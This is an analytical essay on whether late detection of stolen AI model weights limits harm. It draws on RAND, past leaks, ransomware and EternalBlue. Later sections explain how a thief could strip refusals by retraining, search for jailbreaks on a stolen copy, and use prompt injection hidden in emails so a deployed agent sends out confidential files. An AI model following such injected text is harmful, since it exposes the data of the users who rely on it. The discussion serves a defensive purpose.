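# Why detecting the theft of AI model weights after they have been copied protects little

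## Model weights, the stages of a theft, and what can be recovered from other cybercrimes

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses billions of these numbers to compute a reply to the user's text, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and let customers use the models only over the internet. Anyone who breaks in and copies the weights gets the result of the company's most expensive work.

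Victims of other computer crimes often gain a good deal by discovering them afterwards, because they can restore files, freeze payments or change passwords. The developer of a stolen model arguably gains very little, because the thief has a copy that the developer cannot take back. Whether this is right depends on what the thief holds and when the developer discovers the theft.

### What the thief holds

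On disk, a model's weights are an ordinary but very large file or set of files. Their size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A 2024 study of weight theft by RAND, an American research organisation, put frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the range of terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their closed models, so this figure is a rough guide. The large size helps the defender somewhat, because transferring terabytes is easier to notice than transferring a few documents. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists it among the defender's main advantages, though how much it helps depends on how fast a thief can copy the weights.

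Model weights are worth stealing because making them costs far more than running them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the cost of data and research. It estimated that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones they describe.

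A thief also needs suitable hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many engineers must know, and thought that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, called the remaining requirements "fairly small potatoes" in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He was comparing them with the effort of training such a model from scratch, so they could still be large for a thief without a data centre.

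Once the model runs on the thief's own machines, the developer no longer controls it. A company that hosts its model can read users' requests and act on them. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, in some cases in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. This oversight depends on requests passing through the company's computers. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but as Nevo pointed out, whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. In practice, the thief has the same control as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use and modify.

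### The stages of a theft

A theft of weights over a network has six stages. The intruder gets in, moves through the network towards the machines that hold the model, gains access to the weights, copies them out, rebuilds a working model elsewhere, and uses it. Nevo described the first three stages to Rodriguez and Harris, and added that the intruder must stay unnoticed throughout. Gaining access to the weights can be a substantial obstacle, since the developer may have encrypted them or locked them inside a protected device.

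The early stages can last a long time. In the SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019 and has been linked by investigators to Russian foreign intelligence, the attackers planted a hidden access point in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose about 200 of these organisations to pursue. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before it contacted its controllers, who used it to copy emails and documents and to spread further through each network. According to Nevo, the attackers had undetected access for about 14 months. Nobody has said that they took model weights, but the case suggests how many chances a defender may have, and miss, before anything valuable is stolen.

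An insider with permission to read the weights starts at the third stage, so alarms built to detect a stranger entering the network won't go off. Nevo calculated that if 50 employees have full read access and the company is 98 percent sure of each, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. This treats the employees as independent, and he chose 98 percent for illustration. Even so, it suggests that in some thefts the defender will be able to detect only the copying itself.

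A copy is complete when the thief holds enough of the weights, outside the owner's control, to rebuild a working model. A thief who is cut off halfway through the transfer usually has nothing usable. In-time detection means noticing the theft early enough to stop it before the copy is complete. Late detection means noticing it after that, whether the thief is still assembling the model or has been using it for a year.

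Let C be the time from the intruder's entry to the completion of the copy, D the dwell time (the time from entry to discovery) and R the time the defender needs to react, for instance by cutting the connection. Detection is in time if

D + R < C.

If an alarm sounds shortly before the theft is complete and R is longer than the time left, the thief still gets the weights, just as if the alarm had come afterwards. A system can therefore detect intrusions quite reliably and still fail to protect weights.

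The value of late detection depends on how much of the harm can still be avoided. Suppose a completed theft would cause a total loss L if nobody ever discovered it, and discovery lets the victim or the authorities avoid a share r of that loss. Late detection is then worth r × L, before subtracting the cost of the response. The recoverable share r differs greatly from one crime to another.

### What discovery recovers in other crimes

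Ransomware victims get most of their data back, even after the attack has succeeded. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the security company Sophos, of 2,158 organisations hit in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of cases. Of the victims whose data was encrypted, 66 percent restored files from backups, 48 percent paid the ransom (some did both), and only 2 percent got nothing back. Recovery cost a mean of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. These figures are the victims' own answers, and Sophos, which paid for the survey, sells defences.

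Encryption was still less likely to succeed when the firewall gave early warning. It succeeded in half of the attacks that the firewall flagged before the ransomware ran, 65 percent of those it flagged only afterwards, and 71 percent of those it never flagged. Early warning may not explain all of this difference, since organisations with good firewalls probably have other good defences too.

When criminals encrypt a victim's data, a backup restores the victim's use of it. In 16 percent of the attacks in the survey, the criminals also stole the data, and a backup cannot make stolen data secret again. The developer of a stolen model is in the same position. It still has the weights and can keep serving customers, but it is no longer the only one who has them.

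Ransom payments can sometimes be recovered. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which operates a major fuel pipeline in the United States, paid a group called DarkSide about 75 bitcoins, worth some $4.4 million at the time according to Krebs on Security (2021). A month later the government seized 63.7 of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* explains that investigators followed the coins through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, which is roughly like a password. The government recovered 85 percent of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

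Fraudulent bank transfers are a similar case with far more data. The FBI runs a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before the criminals can move it on. The team stepped in on 3,900 incidents in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion in those incidents, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58 percent. For transfers within the United States the rate was 61 percent, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting those transfers from the total leaves a rate of about 52 percent for transfers abroad. In one case from August 2025, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 to an impostor posing as their attorneys, and the whole sum was still in the receiving account when the FBI's request arrived.

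The 58 percent covers only the incidents that the team took on, presumably those where a freeze still had a chance, and it counts frozen money that victims may not have got back yet. The frozen sum was about 3 percent of the nearly $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre that year. Much of the outcome depends on speed, which is why the FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence". Still, r can be well above one half for a victim who reports quickly. Money, like a bitcoin, is in one place at a time, so the thief no longer has what the authorities hold.

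Stolen credentials are closer to weights, because a thief can copy a password or an access key any number of times. Yet their theft is among the easiest to undo. When the owner revokes a password, every copy becomes worthless at once, including copies the owner does not know about. Revocation stops further withdrawals but does not recover money already taken, such as the $359.7 million in losses from the roughly 4,700 account takeover complaints the FBI received in 2025. Still, the example shows that ease of copying does not by itself make a theft irreversible. A credential has value because a system the owner controls accepts it, and the owner can make that system reject it.

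Personal records have no such lock. In December 2024 an intruder stole student and staff data from PowerSchool, a company whose software serves over 60 million students. PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the data deleted, received what it described as assurances and evidence that the thieves would do so, and told its customers that the data no longer existed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that about five months later, criminals were trying to extort school districts with what PowerSchool believed to be the same data, which included names, medical notes and some Social Security numbers. The company offered those affected credit monitoring, which may limit certain kinds of fraud but could not make the medical notes private again.

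PowerSchool's experience does not seem to be unusual. In February 2024 the British police took over the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group in the world. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reports that the police obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys, which victims could use to recover files locked in years of attacks. The police also found stolen data belonging to victims who had paid for its deletion. The raid therefore undid part of the encryption but none of the copying. The police had also seized the servers that the group's affiliates used to steal data, which removed the copies on those servers but could not show that no others existed.

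Stolen model weights are like stolen personal records in that the developer has no reliable way to undo the theft. The developer still has its own copy, so restoring a backup doesn't help. The weights can't be frozen the way stolen money can, because copies can sit on any number of disks at once. The thief can also run the model without the developer's permission, unless the developer has encrypted the file and kept the key out of the thief's reach. If the thief promises to delete the weights, or a court orders it, the developer can't check that it was done. In the extreme case, the model becomes public, and RAND notes that there is then no longer any value in securing particular copies of it.

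Stolen weights differ from stolen personal records in two ways, either of which might make r somewhat higher for weights. Anyone with a laptop can use a list of Social Security numbers, but running a frontier model requires serious hardware. A model also loses value as better ones appear, which does not happen to a medical history. Even with these differences, the developer has nothing comparable to a backup, a freeze or a revocation.

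### Copying, unauthorised access and distillation

Press reports often speak of "stealing" a model when nobody has copied its weights. One such act is using a model without authorisation while it remains on its owner's computers. In a prominent example from April 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited set of users. On launch day, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and gained access through an outside contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence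 of any effect on its core systems.

The group still had access weeks later, which reflects poorly on the company. But the group had not copied the model, which was running on machines the group did not control. Once Anthropic discovered the access, however late, it could shut the group out, leaving it with only the answers it had already received. Unauthorised access is therefore like a stolen password, and detecting it late can still be worth a lot.

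The same applies to LLMjacking, in which criminals run their own work on somebody else's model at the owner's expense. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for unprotected AI services and uses them to plan break-ins. The security company Symantec caught it with a decoy service, which logged more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them scans or attempts to use stolen keys. The criminals take only access to the model, although Symantec's researchers write of "the stolen model". The owner can end the theft, at least on that machine, by closing the exposed service or cancelling the key.

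Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to imitate it, is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that American developers accuse foreign rivals of doing this on a large scale, that some observers suspect it is behind the progress of Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and that China rejects the accusations. The imitator never holds the original weights. It must pay to train its own, and the resulting model may perform worse than the original.

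A developer that notices suspicious querying can ban the accounts, but it cannot recall the answers already given. It has even less control over rivals who buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Distillation therefore resembles the copying of weights in that the developer cannot take back what has been obtained. But the imitator collects its material gradually, over very many exchanges, so a developer that detects the effort halfway through can still withhold the rest, which is impossible once a weight file has been fully copied.

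## The case that detection after copying comes too late

A developer that discovers a completed theft learns something, but it may be able to do very little with the knowledge. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Copies of a weight file are perfect, and making more of them costs next to nothing.
2. The owner has no technical hold on a copy that sits on someone else's machines.
3. A thief can train the model further and so remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it.
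4. Most of the harm follows from possession of the weights.

If all four claims are true, the recoverable share r is small, and late detection is worth little. Perfect copying and the developer's lack of control over the copy mean only that the developer cannot get it back. Whether harm must follow depends on what the thief can do with the model and whether anyone can interfere.

### From an irreversible copy to an irreversible loss

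RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already been "irreversibly leaked". It also described abusing a model without restrictions or monitoring as "eminently feasible" for whoever holds the weights. RAND said that planning for the period after a theft matters, but left it outside the scope of its study. The report therefore supports the claim that a leak is irreversible, but does not examine how much of the harm a developer or a government could still prevent.

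Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice the theft at all. To learn of it, the developer has to find traces of the intrusion or hear about the theft from somebody else.

LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access but not weights, shows by contrast what it means to have no hold on a copy. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, an underground service that sells unlimited use of leading AI models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers think it can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. Yet Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked the keys.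 If Jet Night had been running copied weights on its own servers, there would have been no keys to revoke, and its customers would have noticed nothing when the theft came to light. (An encrypted copy is different if the thief lacks the key.)

A model's built-in safeguards do not help much either, because a thief can train them away, for instance on examples of the model complying with dangerous requests. Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris that there is "almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing a model once they have its weights.

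Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made much the same point in July 2026 about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that he wrote that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to such models or to monitor their use. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, had just signed a letter defending open models, and Amodei disputed its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Outside researchers may well develop better safeguards when they can study the weights, but a thief has no reason to install them.

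The premise about possession is the most open to doubt, because the thief has to run the model, usually for some time, before most of the damage is done. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the loss is limited because better models soon appear. Nevo thought this was relevant to competition between countries, though even there a theft might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried about someone using a model to do "something terrible", and in that case he thought it wouldn't matter that the developer had a more capable model a few months later.

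These two harms probably have different values of r. A competitor gains from a stolen model month by month, so interrupting its use halfway through would prevent part of the loss. The size of that part depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. A group planning a biological attack might need the model's help only once, and if it gets that help before anyone discovers the theft, cutting off later use prevents none of the harm. Nevo said in 2024 that AI's contribution to biological weapons was still under debate, and he presented it as a risk to prepare for. In both cases, someone has to find the thief and disrupt what they are doing, because the developer has no control over the copied file.

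### The letters from Congress

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the top Democrat on the House select committee on China, put the argument starkly in letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He warned that if a hostile non-state group stole the weights of an advanced model, it could endanger all of humanity, and that if China stole them, it could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. Alexandra Alper reported on the letters for Reuters in a story whose French version is titled *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

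The single click fairly describes how a copy is completed, but it exaggerates the consequences. China would need a lot of hardware to serve a stolen frontier model to many users, and American developers would keep training new models. This objection applies less to Khanna's warning about a hostile group, which would not need to serve many users or keep up with the newest models.

Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other adversaries to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. Alper noted that few cases of weight theft are known, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of distillation by Chinese companies.

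Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had sent similar letters to nine companies in April. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators were mainly concerned about employees with ties to China. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), they asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government when they detect a threat. Khanna and the senators all treat a theft as a disaster, yet they also want to hear about attempts that the companies have detected. They presumably think that a government can use the information even if the developer can't.

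OpenAI did make a statement about its weights soon afterwards, but in response to a different event. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI said it had no indication at that point that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a Vox article. Prosecutors have charged him only under a law on recording, and his lawyer stressed that they do not accuse him of stealing trade secrets, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

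There is no reason to think OpenAI's statement is false. But because copying removes nothing, a company can only say that it has found no traces, and how reassuring that is depends on how well it looked. The recorder had been in the room for days before anyone found it. Five people familiar with the company told The Indian Express that staff had raised concerns about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

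### What Meta and Mistral could do after their leaks

Two leaks show what happens when a developer learns of a completed copy almost at once. Neither involved a break-in at the developer.

In late February 2023 Meta began accepting applications for access to LLaMA, a family of language models meant for approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. About a week later, on 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download the models, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). *Runaway LLaMA*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the link led to all four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they total about 236 gigabytes. As far as Nevo knew, a single person who had the weights decided to publish them. If so, the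 leaker's download would have looked like any other approved applicant's, and Meta would have had no suspicious transfer to interrupt.

Meta almost certainly found out soon. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that somebody proposed adding the download link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a joke about the application process. By then people were already using the models. gHacks' *Brace for impact* records that on 4 March, one day after the link appeared, a user reported that he had finished the download and was running the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. A single high-end gaming graphics card has that much.

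Meta asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to take down LLaMA weights that users had uploaded, and later in March it sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the weights. Both sites complied. But the original link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it to one another, so Meta could not stop the sharing by having a central server shut down. Takedowns also could not delete copies that people had already saved. The models spread through online communities of AI enthusiasts, and Fortune (2023) wrote five days after the leak that anyone could download LLaMA, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished.

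The leak from the French AI company Mistral took a similar course in January 2024. An anonymous user put the files of an unknown model called Miqu online, and a link to them appeared on 4chan the same day, The Decoder reports. Some users suspected that Mistral had released the model itself, since the company often published models without announcing them. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. He described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly".

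Mistral confirmed the leak within days, though Mensch did not say when the company first knew. He does not seem to have publicly pressed for a takedown. Instead, he commented under the files on Hugging Face that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a model comes from. This may have helped Mistral recognise its model, but it did not prevent anyone from running it.

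Somebody had quantised the copy, storing each weight with fewer digits to make the file smaller and easier to run, so it only approximated the original. Even so, according to The Decoder, users who tested it found it as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most tests, and it beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark. The argument would therefore still hold with a weaker first premise, because a thief can do very well with an approximate copy, which is also faster to move.

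In both cases the developer knew within days, and detection after copying is unlikely to come much sooner, but neither developer regained control over the copies already downloaded. This is good evidence that a leak is irreversible, but much weaker evidence about how much harm it does. Meta had been giving LLaMA "to pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo put it, and planned to publish it anyway, so he did not consider the leak a major event for security. The model Mistral lost control of was an old one that it had not guarded closely either. When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", but any such effect would be hard to separate from that of the many models that companies have since published deliberately.

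Unlike these leakers, who told the world what they had done, a state that stole weights would have good reasons to keep its copy hidden. An alerted developer would look for the way in and close it, and publishing the model would make it available to the state's own rivals. The developer might learn of the theft only after months, or never, and there would be no website to which it could send a takedown request. But while only the state holds the stolen copy, the weights remain secret from criminals, terrorists and other governments, so the developer's own copies are still worth guarding. That is no longer true once anyone can download the model. A secret theft may therefore be harder to discover than the LLaMA leak, but discovering it could prevent more of the loss.

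### The argument as a formula

A simple model shows how much depends on r. Let

Expected loss = q × L × (1 − d) × (1 − e × r),

where

- q is the chance that someone attempts a theft,
- L is, as before, the full loss from an undiscovered theft,
- d is the chance that the developer stops the copy in time,
- e is the chance that it discovers a completed copy later,
- r is the recoverable share.

The factor 1 − d is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and 1 − e × r is the average share of the loss that remains after a success.

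Suppose an attempt is certain (q = 1), the full loss is 100, and the developer stops 30 percent of attempts (d = 0.3). These numbers, and those for e and r below, are illustrative, not measured. The expected loss is then 70 × (1 − e × r). Now suppose the developer greatly improves late detection, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Recoverable share | Loss at e = 0.5 | Loss at e = 0.9 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
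| r = 0.8 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 22.4 |
| r = 0.1 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 2.8 |

For a ransomware victim with good backups, r might be 0.8, while someone who accepts the four premises might assume 0.1 for stolen weights. The same improvement in detection saves eight times as much in the first case as in the second. With r at 0.1, even a developer that discovered every completed theft would still expect to lose 63.

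The developer could also save the same amount by getting better at stopping copies. If r is 0.1 and e stays at 0.5, raising d from 0.30 to about 0.33 saves as much as raising e from 0.5 to 0.9. If r is 0.8, d would have to rise to about 0.67 to match the same increase in e. This comparison leaves out the cost of each improvement, and raising d by 0.03 against a capable state may be very expensive. Still, if r is as low as 0.1, late detection would have to be far cheaper than prevention to be the better investment.

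One important simplification in the model is that it treats r as a fixed number, although a developer that learns of a theft after a day can presumably save more than one that learns of it after a year. So e × r is an average over early and late discoveries, and a developer could raise it by discovering thefts sooner as well as by discovering more of them. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks suggest that speed does not help to recover the copies. We can't tell from them how speed might affect the rest of the loss, because there was little loss to reduce in either case.

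The model also treats q as independent of e. If thieves expect to be discovered and fear the consequences, better late detection may deter some of them, which would lower q. Suppose that r is only 0.1, but that raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 also reduces the chance of an attempt from 1 to 0.8. The expected loss would fall from 66.5 to about 51, and more than four fifths of that reduction would come from deterrence. Someone can therefore accept that a stolen copy is gone for good and still think late detection worthwhile, either because r is larger than the four premises suggest or because a higher e lowers q.

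## The case that late detection still pays

The best argument for late detection is that it corrects the false belief that nobody else has the weights, even though it can't undo the copy. A developer that doesn't know about a theft may keep the model in service without new precautions, or withhold it from the public to keep it away from a state that already has it. Customers and governments also rely on the belief that nobody else has the weights.

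Sarah A (2026), in *The AI in APT*, a blog post about stolen weights and espionage, opens with a parallel from the Second World War. German commanders encrypted their orders on the Enigma machine and planned as if the messages were secret, while British codebreakers read enough of them to infer troop movements. If the Germans had found out, they could not have taken back what the British had already read, but they could have changed their ciphers and their plans. A developer cannot make a stolen model unreadable again, but it can still change its plans, as can anyone else who was counting on the weights being secret.

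Discovering a completed theft has at least five uses, and different people act on each:

- Attribution: investigators can start looking for the thief.
- Sanctions: a government that is confident who did it can bring charges or restrict trade.
- Eviction: the developer's security team can close the way in before the intruder returns for the next model.
- Warning: software makers, customers, other developers and public authorities can prepare for what the thief may do with the model.
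- Corrected plans: the developer and its government can stop relying on a secret they have lost.

Warning probably does the most for people outside the company, and a stolen hacking tool shows how much it can achieve.

### The warning about EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to break into computers. It belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA) and targeted the way Windows shares files over a network. Schneier (2017) writes in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that the US government, most likely the NSA, found the flaw before 2014. The NSA's director had said that the government tells software makers about 91 percent of the flaws it discovers. It did not tell Microsoft about this one because the exploit was so useful for gathering intelligence, although some of the NSA's staff wanted to.

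In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the NSA's hacking tools. The following January it posted screenshots of a toolkit that included EternalBlue. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, reads the screenshots as a warning that every flaw in the kit could become public at any time. The NSA warned Microsoft at some point. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, cites unnamed sources in reporting that the agency did so after learning of the theft.

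Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Microsoft Blames NSA for 'WannaCry' Cyber Extortion*. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. In May an attacker used the exploit to spread WannaCry, ransomware that copied itself between computers. Within hours, hospitals were turning patients away. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*.

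The warning gave Windows users about a month to install the patch before the exploit became public, and about two months before WannaCry. Without the warning, Microsoft might not have started on a patch until April, and almost every Windows computer might have been vulnerable when WannaCry began to spread. Nobody can count how many infections the warning prevented, but International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* credits the NSA with alerting Microsoft in time to make protection available to many machines.

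But a patch protects only those who install it, and many organisations hadn't. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the government had told the right company but not the public. In Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, he complains that no senior official had announced, "This one is very serious, and we need to protect ourselves." Even WannaCry did not persuade everyone to install the patch. Two years later, EternalBlue was reportedly a key part of an attack on Baltimore's city government (Shen, 2019, *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool*).

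The warning also came late. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the agency disclosed the flaw only when it could no longer prevent the exploit's release. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied to critics that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". This is a reasonable defence of secrecy while nobody else has the exploit. Once somebody else does, the agency gains much less from staying silent, and its silence leaves everyone who uses Windows in danger. Learning of the theft therefore seems to have reversed the agency's decision to keep the flaw secret, although the agency recovered nothing.

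### Warning people about a stolen model

A warning about EternalBlue was useful because every attack with the exploit relied on the same flaw, and one company could release a patch that blocked them all on any computer that installed it. A stolen model that is good at hacking doesn't depend on any particular flaw, since its holder can use it to look for new ones.

Suppose that a share f of the harm still to come depends on fixable weaknesses, and that people fix them in time to prevent a share a of that harm. A warning then adds f × a to the recoverable share r. For EternalBlue, f was close to 1, so the value of a warning depended almost entirely on how many people installed the patch. If they prevented half the harm, the warning added about 0.5. For a stolen hacking model, f might be 0.5 and a might be 0.3, so a warning would add 0.15. These numbers are only illustrative, but both shares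 are likely to be lower for the model, because people would have to fix many flaws that they don't yet know about.

The developer can raise both shares because it still has the model. It can use its own copy to search widely used software for flaws, find many of those that the thief's copy would find, and report them to the companies that can fix them. A careful developer may do some of this before releasing such a model, but knowing that a hostile group has the weights gives it a reason to do more, and sooner.

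Rushed patching can disrupt the systems it is meant to protect. In November 2026, Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI models had temporarily overwhelmed systems, according to a news report summarised in ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). An internal NSA network had gone down after the agency patched serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. If a warning about stolen weights led every bank and hospital to patch in the same week, the patching could do some damage even if the thief never attacked.

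A warning about a general-purpose attack tool can also leave defenders unsure what to fix, because they learn less from it than from news of a new patch. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a framework that uses AI to carry out attacks. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), citing the news site Nextgov, reported the following week that intruders were believed to have used ARTEX to break into an unclassified American intelligence system. The break-in may have come before the warning, so the case doesn't show that anyone ignored the warning.

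If the stolen model could help make biological weapons, f would probably be much smaller. Developing a vaccine takes far longer than writing a software patch, and nobody can prepare vaccines against every agent a group might choose. The developer can't see what a thief asks of a stolen copy, so other people would have to watch for signs outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more strictly, and intelligence agencies could pay more attention to groups they already suspect. These precautions might stop a clumsy group, but they protect much less than an installed patch does.

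The company that discovers a breach is sometimes not the owner of the model. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, reported in early October 2026 that hackers had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In some cases they reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). It is unclear whether the hackers copied usable weights. A second breach followed on 24 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks notified customers on 9 November, 16 days later. A customer who gets such a notice can change its keys and keep its next model somewhere else, which it had no particular reason to do before.

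American agencies have also warned about distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies by name of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Such a warning can help developers interrupt distillation that is still under way. A warning about copied weights comes too late to stop the copying, but it may help another developer notice the same intruder in its own network.

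### The danger to the model still in service

After a theft, the developer usually keeps serving the model to customers. Meanwhile, the thief can study the stolen copy in private for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

An attacker without the weights has to look for jailbreaks by sending prompts to the developer's servers. The attacker sees only the replies, has to pay for each attempt or use many accounts, and may be noticed and banned. A thief with the weights can make any number of attempts unobserved. The thief can also use the model's internals to calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the chance of a particular answer, which is far more efficient than guessing. The developer may see nothing until the thief sends the finished prompt to the deployed model.

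A thief who has trained the refusals out of a stolen copy doesn't need jailbreaks to get answers from it, but could still use them against the model in service, which often has access to other people's data that the copy lacks. Companies let AI models read their email, write their code and operate their internal systems. An attacker who knows which wording the model reliably follows could hide it in an email or on a web page, wait for a company's model to read it, and have the model send out confidential files. The attacker could also sell jailbreaks to people who don't have the hardware to run a stolen model.

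There is some evidence that weaknesses found with full access to a model carry over to models in service. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined the common practice of building products by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further for a particular purpose. The researchers searched for jailbreaks using only the pretrained model, then tried them on models fine-tuned from it, and found that these models had inherited the weaknesses. The pretrained model's internal calculations already contained signs of which jailbreaks would carry over. Using these signs to guide the search produced prompts that carried over considerably more often, across several model families and fine-tuning methods.

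If jailbreaks carry over between versions of the largest commercial models, even a thief with an early version could find jailbreaks that work on the finished product, and a developer could not rely on a fine-tuned update to remove the weaknesses. A thief with the version in service would not need jailbreaks to carry over. However, developers of commercial models often use separate programs to screen prompts and replies. A thief who took only the weights could not test prompts against these programs, so a prompt that works on the stolen copy might still fail against the real service.

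A developer that knows about the theft can run the same search on its own copy and train the model to resist what it finds. *One Leak Away* also proposes a defence that interferes with the internal features that help jailbreaks carry over, and reports that the defence greatly weakened the researchers' own attack without making the model worse at harmless tasks. The developer can also strengthen the screening programs and keep them on different systems from the weights. It can tell customers to limit what the model may do without a person's approval. If the danger is serious enough, it can replace the model early with one it trained separately.

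Developers could take most of these steps without a theft, and arguably they should. But replacing a model early is expensive, and customers dislike restrictions on a product they have paid for. A company is much more likely to accept these drawbacks if it knows that somebody hostile is studying its model.

This part of the loss is also separate from the harm the thief does with the stolen copy. The developer controls the model its customers use, so it can reduce this loss.

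### Plans that assume the weights are secret

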